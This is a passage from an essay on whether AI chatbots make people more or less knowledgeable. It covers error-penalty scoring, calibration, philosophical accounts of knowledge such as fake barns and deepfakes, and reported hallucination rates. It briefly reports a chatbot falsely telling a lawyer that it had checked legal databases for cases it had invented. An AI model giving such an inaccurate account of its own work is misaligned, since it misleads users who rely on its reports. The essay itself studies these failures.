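| 1 | 50% | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | 6 |
| 9 | 90% | −10 | 0 |

Some examiners have used the same arithmetic, taking marks off for wrong answers so that an unsure student did better to leave a blank. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT as examples. They propose testing AI models in this way, with instructions that state how confident a model should be before it answers. If the threshold is *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is the break-even formula solved for *w*. A threshold of 75% therefore means a penalty of 3, although the paper gives it as 2. Most of the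 popular tests they examined gave "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so the error penalty was 0 and guessing was always worthwhile.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method for training models to answer a question or leave it open, depending on the confidence threshold in the request. A pharmacist could then ask for a high threshold and accept more unanswered questions, while someone settling a bet could ask for a low one.

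It is harder to decide how large the error penalty should be. Easwaran gives a reason to set it to at least 1. Someone who believed both that a plant is poisonous and that it is not would be sure to have one true belief and one false one, for a total of 1 − *w*. With a penalty below 1, this person would gain points by contradicting themselves. There is no similar argument for an upper limit, and Easwaran follows James in letting the penalty vary with a person's values. Kalai and colleagues say that an ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm from an error, which would depend on the problem, the use and the users. Using a single penalty for all of a person's beliefs is therefore a simplification, since an error about the houseplant should carry a larger penalty than an error about the rivers.

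The accuracy in the formula also depends on what people ask. Olsson imagines a weather forecaster who always says that it will rain, so she is right only on wet days. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time when the true answer is yes and 60% of the time when it is no. If the true answer to half of a person's questions is yes, the chatbot is right 77.5% of the time, just above the break-even accuracy for a penalty of 3. If the person mostly asks about rumours, and the true answer is yes only a fifth of the time, the chatbot is right 67% of the time, which is below break-even.

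Knowing that a source makes mistakes is not in itself a reason to stop believing it. Easwaran's Dr. Truthlove, who loves believing truths and hates believing falsehoods, has written a book. She believes every claim in it but also believes it contains at least one error, because every earlier book on the subject did. A chatbot user could be in the same position. If the error penalty is 3 and each answer is 90% likely to be true, the user does best to believe each of twenty answers. If the errors are independent, there is about an 88% chance that at least one answer is false, so the user does best to believe that too. These beliefs can't all be true, but giving up any of them would lower the user's expected score.

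### When AI replaces another source

Break-even accuracy compares believing a source with having no opinion, so it is the wrong test for someone who would otherwise have believed something else. Goldman suggests asking which of several possible practices would do best, which can give quite a different answer.

Suppose a chatbot is right 85% of the time, and the user would otherwise have believed a friend who is right 80% of the time. If the error penalty is 9, both are below the break-even accuracy of 90%, and the user would be better off believing neither. But replacing the friend with the chatbot is still an improvement, whatever the penalty, because over a hundred questions the user gains five true beliefs and avoids five false ones. Conversely, a chatbot that is right 95% of the time is above break-even, but a user who gives up a reference book that is right 99% of the time to rely on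 it ends up with four fewer true beliefs and four more false ones per hundred questions.

The error penalty matters again if the old method left some questions open. Imagine someone who looks up ten questions, answers seven correctly and gives up on three. The chatbot answers all ten and gets nine right, so switching to it adds two true beliefs and one false one. This is a gain if the penalty is below 2 and a loss if it is above 2. So two people who set different penalties could agree on how accurate the chatbot is and what people did before it, yet disagree about whether it makes people more knowledgeable.

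When a chatbot's answer replaces a user's false belief with a true one, the user gains 1 + *w* points, 1 for the true belief and *w* for dropping the false one. A user who knew the right answer but accepts a false one from the chatbot loses the same amount. A chatbot could therefore do the most good for people who have many false beliefs and the most harm to people who already know the subject but defer to the chatbot anyway.

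### How confident the user is

So far the user has either believed an answer or had no opinion, but a user can also think an answer is probably right. *Guesswork* (2026), a forthcoming book about the accuracy of credences, points out that a credence between 0 and 1 is neither true nor false, although some credences seem more accurate than others. A common measure of accuracy is squared error. The loss is the square of the distance between the person's credence and 1 if the claim is true, or 0 if it is false. A lower loss means a more accurate credence.

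A source might be right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question. A credence of .5 can represent having no opinion.

| The user's credence in the answer | Loss if it is true | Loss if it is false | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| .9, matching the source's accuracy | .01 | .81 | .09 |
| 1, complete certainty | 0 | 1 | .10 |
| .5, no opinion | .25 | .25 | .25 |

When the source is very accurate, certainty is a little worse than a credence that matches the source's accuracy, but both are much better than no opinion. If the source is right only 70% of the time, a matching credence has an expected loss of .21 and certainty has one of .30, which is worse than the .25 for no opinion. In general, certainty has an expected loss of 1 − *a*, where *a* is the source's accuracy, so it is worse than no opinion whenever the source is right less than 75% of the time.

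This equals the break-even accuracy for an error penalty of 3 because the measure of accuracy implies the same penalty. Compared with having no opinion, someone who is certain reduces their loss by .25 if they are right and increases it by .75 if they are wrong, so a confident error on a yes-or-no question counts three times as much as a confident truth.

The threshold is lower for questions with more possible answers. If there are four, and we add up the squared errors over all of them, being certain of the source's answer is more accurate on average than spreading credence evenly once the source is right more than 62.5% of the time. The threshold approaches 50% as the number of possible answers grows. This is because someone with no idea which of a hundred years is right has a credence of only .01 in the true one, so they have little accuracy to lose.

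Goldman's credence score would miss the harm done by overconfidence. With a source that is right 90% of the time, a user with a credence of .9 can expect a score of .9 × .9 + .1 × .1 = .82, whereas a user who is certain can expect .90. This is because the score rises in a straight line with credence. Going from .9 to 1 gains .1 if the answer is true and loses .1 if it is false, and the answer is usually true. To maximize their expected score, people should be certain of anything that is more than 50% likely. With squared error, the same step reduces the error by .01 if the answer is true but increases it by .19 if it is false. Because Goldman's score rewards excessive trust, it cannot be used to test the worry that trusting chatbots too much does harm.

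### Readers who allow for mistakes

A source that gives both true and false answers need not make anyone worse off. *Results on inquiry and truth possession* (Goldman and Shaked, 1991) shows that, under a certain assumption, every experiment on average brings the scientists who perform it closer to the truth. Goldman later applied the idea to testimony. Suppose someone correctly estimates how likely a source is to give a certain answer if that answer is true, and how likely if it is false, and then revises their credence by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for taking account of new evidence. On average, their credence in the truth will rise.

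For example, someone with a credence of .5 in the truth asks a source that is right 90% of the time, whichever answer is true. They then have a credence of .9 in whatever the source told them. Nine times in ten this is the truth, and otherwise they have a credence of .1 in the truth, so their credence in the truth averages .82. Someone who starts with a credence of only .2 in the truth ends up at about .63 on average.

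The result also requires that the person not be completely certain at the start, since no evidence would then move them. And how likely the source is to give an answer must depend on whether that answer is true, or its answers provide no evidence. Even a chatbot that was right only 60% of the time would slightly reduce such a reader's expected squared error, from .25 to .24.

This rules out reading premise 3 as the claim that any mixture of truths and falsehoods makes people less knowledgeable. A mixture leaves people worse informed than having no opinion only if they give it more weight than it deserves. Premise 3 therefore depends on premise 1, which holds that people accept AI answers largely as given.

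Goldman admits that judging a source's reliability correctly isn't easy. Fallis (2002), in *Goldman on Probabilistic Inference*, argues that it is harder than it sounds, and that being likely to end up closer to the truth, in Goldman's sense, is less valuable than it sounds. With chatbots, part of the difficulty is that accuracy can vary by subject. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time about geography and 65% of the time about medicine, and someone asks it equally often about each. They notice that it is right 80% of the time overall and give every answer a credence of .8. They are well calibrated over all their questions, but their expected squared error on medicine is .25, the same as if they had no opinion. If the chatbot were any less accurate about medicine, they would do better not to ask it about that subject.

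### Misinformed and uninformed people

Political scientists have some evidence that false beliefs are worse than having no opinion, a question the formulas leave open. In *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship*, Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues (2000) distinguish uninformed people from misinformed people, who confidently hold wrong beliefs. They found that Americans were misinformed about welfare, and that this made it harder to teach them the correct facts.

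Shared errors can do more damage than scattered ones. If some voters greatly overestimate a programme's cost and others greatly underestimate it, their mistakes may roughly cancel out in an election. Jerit and Zhao (2020) note that this does not happen when large parts of the public are wrong in the same direction. A false belief can also lead people to act when they would otherwise have done nothing. In *It Isn't What We Don't Know that Gives Us Trouble*, Hochschild and Einstein (2014) argue that people who act politically on false "knowledge" about climate change can slow the response to global warming and cause harm.

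These findings may not apply to everything people ask a chatbot. Many people take sides on welfare and climate change, and they may hold on to an error because it supports their side. Hardly anyone has that reason to keep believing the wrong year for a treaty. A person who got the wrong year from a chatbot might drop it as soon as someone corrected them, but someone would have to notice the error first.

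False beliefs can be so common that people score worse on a test than they would by guessing. Gapminder (2017), an organisation that tests what the public knows about the world, asked people in fourteen rich countries 12 questions, each with three possible answers. Someone choosing at random would get 4 right on average, but the people tested averaged 2.2. Gapminder's *Fact Question 1* reports that only 7% of about 12,000 people knew that 60% of girls in low-income countries finish primary school. Gapminder's *Sustainable Development Misconceptions Study 2020* reports that 5% of those who took an 18-question test in four Nordic countries got every question wrong. If each question had three options, fewer than one random guesser in a thousand would do that badly.

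Ignorance alone can't explain such results, because people with no opinion would guess and get about a third right. If everyone either knew the answer, had a false belief, or guessed evenly among the three options, then false beliefs must account for at least 45% of the answers in the 2017 survey. The share is 45% if nobody knew any of the answers, and it rises by two percentage points for every percentage point of answers that people knew.

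The surveys are weaker evidence about how confident people were. Someone who leaned slightly towards a wrong option would choose it just as a convinced person would, so not all the people Gapminder surveyed were misinformed in Kuklinski's sense. Gapminder also runs these surveys to fight misconceptions, and its questions are not a random sample of things worth knowing.

Survey results show that people can acquire systematic errors without chatbots. Some of these errors are beliefs that used to be true. When 22% of respondents correctly said that about 80% of people have some access to electricity, many of the others may have been thinking of how things were in the past. Gapminder's *Thirty years ago, 56% of the world's population lived in low-income countries* notes that the wrong answers to that question were right a long time ago. On subjects like these, even a fairly unreliable chatbot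 could leave people knowing more, because it would mostly be replacing false beliefs.

### Harmless errors and large numbers of new truths

Philosophers have disagreed about whether the aim of believing truths and avoiding falsehoods covers every subject. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a version by William Alston that covers only "matters of interest and importance", and Goldman likewise counts only answers to questions that interest the person. On these views, a false belief about the number of steps in a lighthouse might not count as a loss. But if a question is too trivial for an error to count, a true answer to it should not count for much either, so leaving out trivial questions reduces both the gains and the losses from asking a chatbot.

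Near misses are a better example of harmless errors. Someone who believes that a treaty came into force in 1921, when it was 1920, has a false belief but a much better idea of when it happened than someone who couldn't name the century. If knowing more means having a picture of the world that is more like the world, as Treanor proposes, this person knows more than they did when they had no opinion. They should gain points for their answer, which is impossible if every false belief carries the same penalty. A fair test of AI answers would have to record how far off the wrong ones were.

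Other errors lead to further false beliefs, because people draw conclusions from them. If a chatbot told Tomas that the tide at his harbour turns only once a day, he would work out the wrong time for every high tide and be wrong about when he could take a boat out. Lena, who asks unrelated questions and never connects the answers, would have only the one false belief. Reasoning from what one knows therefore increases both the value of true answers and the harm from false ones.

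A stronger objection is that people may gain so many truths from chatbots that a few errors hardly matter. Its force depends partly on whether we look at the total or the proportion. Suppose someone has 1,000 beliefs, 950 of them true, and a chatbot adds 90 truths and 10 errors. The share of their beliefs that are true falls from 95% to about 94.5%, but with an error penalty of 3 their score rises by 60. The share alone is a poor measure, because a person could raise it to 100% by giving up every belief except a single true one. Alston's earlier statement of the aim, in the same encyclopedia, includes both a large body of beliefs and a good ratio of truths to falsehoods. It doesn't specify how to weigh the two against each other, which anyone who sets an error penalty has to do.

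When people would otherwise have had no opinion, relying on mostly accurate AI answers leaves them knowing more, unless false beliefs count much more heavily than true ones. Someone who asked a thousand such questions and believed every answer from a source that was right nine times in ten would gain about 900 true beliefs and 100 false ones. This person would know less overall only if each false belief cancelled more than nine true ones. That is hard to believe when the questions are about the lengths of rivers, but much easier to believe when they are about doses of medicine.

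## Whether a true belief taken from a mixed source is knowledge

Scoring true and false beliefs gives the person with a thousand questions credit for about 900 new truths. Some philosophers would refuse that credit. A person can hold a true belief without knowing it, as Steve did when he judged the Yankees by their uniforms. If a source mixes falsehoods with its truths, the people who believe it may be in Steve's position even when it tells them the truth. The argument runs:

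1. A person knows something only if it is true and the way they came to believe it could not easily have given them a false belief.
2. Someone who simply believes a chatbot would have believed a false answer as readily as a true one.
3. The chatbot could easily have given a false answer.

Conclusion: even when the answer is true, the user does not know it.

On this argument, the person who asked ten questions in a week ends up with eight true beliefs, two false ones and no new knowledge. Even if all ten answers had happened to be true, they would still know none of them. The size of the error penalty doesn't affect this result. But the argument shows a decline in knowledge only if the sources that chatbots replace gave people knowledge more often, so, like the scoring argument, it requires a comparison with those sources.

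### The barn and the newspaper

The best-known support for premise 1 is a story that Goldman published in 1976 and credited to the philosopher Carl Ginet. Henry is driving through the countryside, sees a barn, and correctly believes that it is a barn. But the district is full of facades that look exactly like barns from the road, and Henry happens to have looked at the only real one. Nothing is wrong with his eyesight or reasoning, but many philosophers say he doesn't know it is a barn, because he would have believed the same of any facade he passed.

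One explanation is that knowledge has to come from a reliable process, one that usually produces true beliefs, and glancing from a car is not a reliable way to identify barns in that district. But high reliability doesn't seem to be enough. Someone who believes their lottery ticket will lose, just because the odds are so long, is almost certain to be right, yet few people would say this person knows it. After reading the result in a respected newspaper, the person does know, even if newspapers misprint results more often than any given ticket wins.

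Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, uses the idea of safety to explain why someone can learn that a lottery ticket lost from a good newspaper but not from the odds alone. A belief is safe if, formed in the same way, it could not easily have been false. A belief based on the odds is unsafe because only a few balls need to fall differently for the ticket to win, whereas a good newspaper takes care to print the right numbers. Pritchard accepts that chatbots are reliable, meaning that their answers are very probably true. But he argues that they are unsafe, because the process that produces their true answers can easily produce false ones, in surprising places. He concludes that believing something only because a chatbot said it is not a way to know it.

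He compares this to a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. Nobody would trust it, but that may be because failure would mean death. Most people would be content with a car that started on 99 mornings out of 100. The lottery is a better example because little depends on what the ticket holder believes.

A different kind of case comes from Gilbert Harman's book *Thought* (1973). Jill reads in a newspaper that a political leader has been assassinated. The report is true, and the reporter saw the shooting. But the leader's associates, fearing a coup, have announced on television that the bullet killed a bodyguard instead. Everyone except Jill has heard the announcement, and people who have also seen the newspaper don't know what to believe. Harman thinks Jill doesn't know the leader is dead, since she is sure of it only because she missed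 the announcement.

A defeater is evidence that undermines a person's claim to know something. It can count against the belief itself, as the broadcast does, or against the source, as when someone learns that their thermometer sticks. Most philosophers agree that a defeater matters once a person has it. Harman suggests, more controversially, that it can also matter when it is widespread but the person hasn't come across it. A user who has read about chatbots inventing court cases has evidence against the source, but one who has missed every such story may be in Jill's position.

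Evidence of occasional mistakes is a weak defeater, though. Newspapers print corrections, but people still think readers can learn the football results from them. The evidence is a stronger defeater if mistakes are common, or if the user can't tell which answers are at risk. A reader who gives every answer a credence of .9 because the source is right nine times in ten has responded well to this evidence. But this reader may not know that a given answer is true, just as a lottery ticket holder who is sensibly confident of losing may not know it before the draw.

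### How fakes affect people who are not fooled

Henry's knowledge is in doubt even though no facade has fooled him. Blake-Turner (2020) argues in *Fake news, relevant alternatives, and the degradation of our epistemic environment* that false stories can similarly take knowledge away from people who never believe them.

Blake-Turner starts from the view that people know something if they are in a position to rule out every relevant alternative to it. A detective who has eliminated the valet and the gardener knows that the butler did it, provided there are no other serious suspects. Suppose somebody then mentions that the butler has a twin sister, and the witnesses could not have told the two apart. The detective no longer knows that the butler did it, because in Blake-Turner's view drawing attention to an alternative is enough to make it relevant.

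His main example concerns Colin Kaepernick, the American football player who knelt during the national anthem in 2016 to protest police violence. Suppose you know that he was the first quarterback to protest this way. In 2018 a false story spread on social media that another quarterback, Tim Tebow, had done it in 2012. Even if you don't believe the story, you may be unable to rule it out, just as you cannot rule out that the number of stars is even. And if you can rule it out, the story may still make you wonder whether some other player knelt first.

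This seems to make knowledge far too easy to lose. Blake-Turner considers a stranger at a bus station who announces that Barack Obama was born in Argentina. He answers the objection by saying that most people have plenty of evidence against the stranger's claim, so they still know where Obama was born, but that people with hardly any evidence do lose this knowledge. The second part of his answer is hard to accept, because a stranger's baseless remark gives nobody a reason to doubt anything, and it is odd that it should have the same effect as a good reason for doubt.

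His other argument depends less on what a person happens to be thinking about. A community's epistemic environment is everything that makes knowledge easier or harder for its members to get, including its experts, its instruments and what people can reasonably believe about one another's honesty. He argues that fake news degrades this environment by putting more alternatives into circulation, weakening people's confidence in what others tell them, and making them habitually doubtful. Blake-Turner thinks this is a loss even when the doubt is reasonable, because people who rightly distrust what they hear still learn less from it. He admits that he has only anecdotal evidence that fake news weakens confidence.

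A chatbot that gives one confident answer raises no alternatives, so it may do less of the first kind of damage than a social media feed full of rival stories. But a notice under the chat window that the chatbot can make mistakes does raise one. If drawing attention to a possibility is enough to make it relevant, a warned user could lose knowledge that an unwarned user keeps, which is a strange thing to say about a useful warning. The argument about the environment applies more naturally to chatbots. If people learn that fluent, well-organised writing is often wrong, they will have reason to trust it less, even when a careful person wrote it.

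Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, describes the damage from deepfakes in terms of information. Deepfakes are realistic videos, made with machine learning, that typically show people saying or doing things they never said or did. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, explains Fallis's comparison with snakes. The colouring of a coral snake carries the information that the snake is venomous. Harmless king snakes with similar colouring reduce that information, even though the coral snake itself hasn't changed, because the gap between how likely the pattern is on a venomous snake and on a harmless one is now smaller.

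Suppose a rumour that a politician insulted a voter is 10% likely to be true. There is a 90% chance that a convincing video will turn up if the rumour is true, and a 1% chance if it is false. Someone who sees such a video should be about 91% confident that the insult happened. If deepfakes raise the 1% chance to 30%, a viewer should be only 25% confident, even if the video is genuine.

Harris adds that a fake need not exist to do this. If the politician's opponents were about to make one and stopped only because the real video appeared, viewers could still very easily have been fooled. In his view, the threat depends on how prone an environment is to contain convincing fakes of a relevant kind. This explains why fakes threaten knowledge that a politician used a slur more than knowledge that the politician uttered a platitude, which nobody has much reason to fake. It also explains why people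 can still learn things from videos of their friends despite deepfakes of celebrities.

A chatbot's equivalent of the king snake is a false answer worded as fluently as a true one. Such answers matter even if the chatbot has never given one to this question, as long as it was prone to. Harris's restriction to relevant fakes also applies to chatbots, and it limits the problem, since invented court cases may have no bearing on a chatbot's answers about capital cities. His suggestion that people can protect themselves by getting their videos through trusted channels applies less well, because a chatbot delivers its best and worst answers through the same channel.

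Habgood-Coote (2023) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* that fake videos seem much less threatening once we recognise that social norms help make recordings trustworthy. People doctored photographs long before deepfakes, and photographs remained useful as evidence. A news photographer who fakes a picture can lose their career. It is less clear who would face a comparable penalty for one wrong AI answer about a treaty.

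### Judging an answer from a chatbot

Henry could have stopped the car and walked around the barn to check that it was real. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus considers how a chatbot user could check an answer, going through five ways people usually decide whether to believe what they read.

People often rely on a source's authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot have authority, because it has a model of how people write about the world and no separate model of the world. People also consider whether a writer sounds like an expert. This works fairly well with humans, since someone who learns to talk like a physicist usually learns some physics too, but a chatbot can sound like an expert without having the knowledge. A claim's plausibility still helps users reject absurd answers, but it is a poor reason to accept an answer, because a chatbot doesn't indicate whether it is reporting a fact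 or guessing.

Another method is to test a source on a familiar topic and then trust it on an unfamiliar one. Magnus asked ChatGPT about inductive risk, a much-discussed idea in the philosophy of science, and its answers could be pretty good. When he asked about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a related idea that only a handful of papers mention by that name, the answers were often terrible. One answer listed William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis as the thesis's proponents. It would be a coincidence if a human expert's knowledge ran out exactly where the listener's did, but a chatbot's success on one topic is little indication of how well it will do on the next.

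The last method is to consult several sources. Magnus thinks asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once. In 2023 a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had given him were real, and it replied that it had checked legal databases, which it had no way of doing. Consulting traditional sources as well would work, but Magnus wonders why anyone who did that would bother with the chatbot.

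Users also cannot rely on a single figure for accuracy. Magnus argues that no such figure could describe chatbots, because the rate of true answers depends on which chatbot someone asks, when they ask, what they ask about and how they word it. Earlier questions in the same conversation can also matter. When a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, it may have improved in general, or the company may have fixed only that answer.

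Magnus's examples come from 2023, and some of his claims are out of date. Many chatbots can now search the web and link to what they find, so a user who asks about an obscure thesis may get a link to a paper that discusses it. Users can therefore check answers in a way they couldn't in the lawyer's case. But style still isn't a sign of expertise, and success on treaties still isn't good evidence of accuracy about medicine. Accuracy is worth measuring even though it varies, because a user who knew how often a particular chatbot was right about a particular subject would be much better placed than Magnus's user.

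### Testimony and bullshit

People who learn something from a friend usually assume that the friend knows it and is sincere. Magnus and Pritchard hold that chatbots have no beliefs in the ordinary sense, so they can be neither sincere nor insincere. Magnus surveys several other accounts of chatbot output. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller call it quasi-testimony, and Freiman also describes the beliefs people form from it as based on technology, not testimony. Mallory, in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe in which users read the output as if somebody meant it. Mallory adds that trusting a bot may sometimes be more rational than trusting a person.

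Whether users get knowledge may not depend on who wins this debate. People learn the temperature from a thermometer, which has no beliefs. Lackey describes a schoolteacher who is a creationist but teaches evolution well because it is her job. Pritchard thinks her pupils would feel betrayed if they found out, but he agrees that they can and should rely on what she tells them. If they learn about evolution from a teacher who doesn't believe in it, a chatbot's lack of belief can't by itself prevent its users from learning.

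The charge that chatbots produce bullshit, in Frankfurt's sense, raises a similar issue. As Fisher (2024) explains, Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish hard bullshit, in which speakers mean to mislead the audience about their own aims, from soft bullshit, in which speakers are merely indifferent to the truth. They think a chatbot produces at least soft bullshit, because something with no attitudes has no concern for the truth.

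Fisher replies that this conclusion is hasty. Stones on a beach that happen to spell "hi" can't be indifferent speakers, because they don't speak. Under her proposed definition, which doesn't require a mind, a chatbot is bullshitting if it answers a factual question with a claim it has not first assessed for truth. She argues that chatbots can do this, but that suitable safeguards can prevent it. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond, and it made up a story about the incident. When she repeated the request in November, it replied that there was no record of this happening. Fisher took this as a sign that the system had begun checking its answers, although Magnus would point out that one improved reply could have other causes.

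A thermometer is indifferent to truth, but it gives people knowledge because the temperature controls its reading. Even if chatbots are also indifferent to truth, what matters is whether the facts control their answers in some comparable way, through the texts they learned from or the pages they retrieve. Magnus doubts that the facts control chatbots' answers dependably. He discusses an experiment in which researchers trained a language model only on records of the board game Othello and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board. He replies that an ordinary chatbot has also learned from writing about Shakespeare's *Othello* and many other subjects, any of which might affect the move it suggests.

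This suggests a distinction among true answers that is hard to see in the barn story. Sometimes a chatbot gives the right date because many good sources state it, and sometimes it produces a plausible date that isn't based on any source but happens to be right. Someone who believes the second kind of answer is like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock, and hardly any philosopher would say that this person knows the time. Someone who believes the first kind is more like Henry, who was at least looking at a real barn.

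### Two users with the same answer

Suppose Priya asks a chatbot when the Treaty of Versailles came into force, and Oskar asks it when a chapel in his village opened. Both get the answer 1920, believe it, and are right. The chatbot is right 99.9% of the time about famous treaties but only 60% of the time about village chapels. Neither user knows these figures, and the two answers are equally fluent.

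| | Priya (the treaty) | Oskar (the chapel) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the belief true? | Yes | Yes |
| Could the chatbot easily have got this question wrong? | No | Yes |
| Is it knowledge if true belief is enough? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it knowledge if the chatbot must be dependable on this subject? | Yes | No |
| Is it knowledge if the chatbot must be dependable on whatever the user might ask? | No | No |

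If Priya had worded her question differently, she would almost certainly have got the same year. If Oskar had reworded his, he might have been told 1911 or 1934 and would have believed that instead. So it seems that she knows the year and he doesn't, although neither could tell their situation from the other's.

Pritchard's conclusion is harsher: anyone who has only the chatbot's word doesn't know. His evidence is that chatbots can easily produce some false answers, which doesn't show that one could easily have been wrong about the Treaty of Versailles. He could respond that Priya's method is to believe whatever the chatbot tells her, and that this method could easily have given her a false belief on another question. The barn story gives this response some support. If the barn Henry saw had stood there for a century, it could not easily have been a facade. Yet Henry seems not to know that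 it is a barn, because he could easily have looked at a facade instead.

But in that case it matters how likely Priya was to ask about something like the chapel. If she uses chatbots only for well-known facts and looks up local history in the parish records, her method is good. If she asks about everything and believes every answer, we have more reason to doubt that she knows even the date of the treaty. So a user who has learned which topics a chatbot is reliable on might gain knowledge from answers that would give a less selective user only true beliefs.

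### Replies to the argument

Someone might deny that knowledge requires more than true belief. Goldman allows a weak sense of "know" in which true belief is enough, and people often use the word that way. When Gapminder reports that only 7% of people knew how many girls finish primary school, it counts right answers regardless of how people got them. In this sense Priya and Oskar both know, and the only thing wrong with a mixed source is its false answers. Someone who wants to be right about the treaty and doesn't mind how can reasonably say that this is the sense that matters.

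The barn story is also less persuasive than it used to be. Colaço and colleagues (2014), in *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments*, asked members of the public about such cases. Participants were less inclined to say that the person knew than in ordinary cases, but on the whole they still said so, and adding more fakes did not change this. Philosophers can reply that careful thought about a case should count for more than a first reaction, but they disagree with each other about the barns. The story is therefore weak support for the claim that millions of people know nothing they have learned from a chatbot. The argument about Oskar doesn't depend on it, because answers that are wrong four times in ten are too unreliable by ordinary standards.

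The argument may also rule out too much knowledge. Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, finds that an earlier theory of Pritchard's, which handles the fake-barn case well, leads to scepticism about knowledge from online videos in general. Friends and newspapers can be wrong too, but Harris notes that nearly all philosophers accept that people sometimes gain knowledge from what others tell them. A standard strict enough to exclude every chatbot answer might also exclude most of what people learned before chatbots existed, in which case chatbots could not have reduced people's knowledge by much.

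How strict a standard is depends on how narrowly we describe the process that produced the belief, which philosophers call the generality problem. We can describe Priya's process as asking a chatbot, asking a chatbot about a date, or asking a chatbot about a famous treaty, and these might be right 90%, 80% and 99.9% of the time. If the description covers only her one question on that one occasion, the process has a perfect record, because the answer was true. The same problem arises if we use safety instead of reliability, since we still have to decide which nearby mistakes count. The most sensible description may be the one that fits how the person decides what to trust, but two people who choose different descriptions will disagree about what Priya knows.

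Even Pritchard, who claims that trusting a chatbot is not enough for knowledge, thinks that a user who is alert to errors and looks for independent support can still gain it. Someone who follows a link and reads a good page on the treaty believes the date because of the page, and the chatbot has only helped them find it. A link gives much less support to the belief if the user never opens it.

The check also has to be independent of the source. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and a user discards any answer that fails a check. If the check catches nine errors in ten and never rejects a true answer, the user accepts 90 true answers and one false one out of every 100, so about 99% of the accepted answers are true. If the check is instead a second chatbot that shares half of the first one's errors and catches the rest, the user accepts five false answers, and about 95% of the accepted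 answers are true. Checking also takes time, so people will settle fewer questions if knowledge requires more of it.

If the strict form of the argument is right, whether chatbots reduce knowledge depends on what they replace. Someone who switches to a chatbot after relying on a friend who was right 80% of the time loses no knowledge, because the beliefs they took from the friend weren't knowledge either. But someone who switches from a carefully edited reference book may lose a great deal of knowledge, even if the chatbot is nearly as accurate.

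Someone who rejects this argument can still fully accept the argument based on scoring, which depends only on whether beliefs are true or false. But under that scoring, every true answer counts in the chatbot's favour, including Oskar's.

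## How often AI answers are wrong and whether users notice

The accuracy figures for Priya and Oskar were hypothetical, but researchers and AI companies have measured real ones. In results since late 2025, the lowest error rates were below one false claim in a hundred, while in the worst results AI failed to answer more than half of the questions correctly. Much of this difference comes from what the testers asked and what they counted as an error. A company that checks every statement in ordinary conversations will find a much lower error rate than a tester who collects difficult questions and marks only the main answer.

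### What AI companies report

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), a developer's report on how it tested a model, introduced GPT-5.2. According to Aigazine, OpenAI tested the model on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations and had another AI model with web access check the replies. About 0.8% of the claims made by the "Thinking" version were false, but 5.8% of its answers had at least one major error. The second figure is higher because each answer makes several claims. If errors were independent, seven or eight claims per answer would explain the difference.

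OpenAI's newer results are harder to turn into an error rate. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested its new model on conversations in which users had reported factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was much less likely to repeat the reported error. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in normal use. The sample also leaves out conversations in which nobody noticed an error, and unnoticed errors matter most to the argument about AI answers. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

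Tests with a fixed list of questions give absolute rates, but their writers usually want the questions to be hard. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 short factual questions selected from OpenAI's larger SimpleQA set, which had some wrong answers in its key and too many questions on certain topics. About six in ten have a date, a person or a number as the answer, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*. The test is meant to measure what models have retained from training without looking anything up. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro got 72.1% right, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got 70.2% in April 2026, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests. Models do better when they can look things up. In a different set of Google tests, Gemini 3 Pro was right about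 76% of the time from memory and about 84% of the time on questions where it could search the web.

It also matters whether a model leaves a question open instead of giving a wrong answer. On another set of difficult questions, written by people at Anthropic's request or for its internal use, Mythos Preview answered 60.1% correctly, gave no definite answer to 12.9%, and got the other 27% wrong. Someone who believed every definite answer would have been right about 69% of the time. With an error penalty of 1, this person would gain 33 points per hundred questions, but with a penalty of 3 they would lose 21.

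The models that recall the most facts are not necessarily the best at admitting when they don't know an answer. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, came first for recalling facts on a test called AA-Omniscience, but only 15th on a measure of how often models declined to answer or admitted ignorance instead of giving a wrong answer.

### Search summaries

The New York Times asked Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, to audit AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results. Oumi entered 4,326 SimpleQA questions into Google and compared each overview with the known answer and with the passages it cited. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3, according to Search Engine Land.

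In February, 56% of the overviews' correct answers could not be verified from the linked pages, up from 37% in October, according to The Decoder. Only 39% of the February overviews were both correct and fully supported by the sources they cited.

Oumi calls a third of the claims in the overviews hallucinated because the cited passages did not support them. Some of those claims may still be true, and Oumi acknowledges that Google's model may have drawn on text it did not cite. The 91% covers only the answer to each question, so an overview counted as correct could give the right year for a treaty and add a false detail about who signed it.

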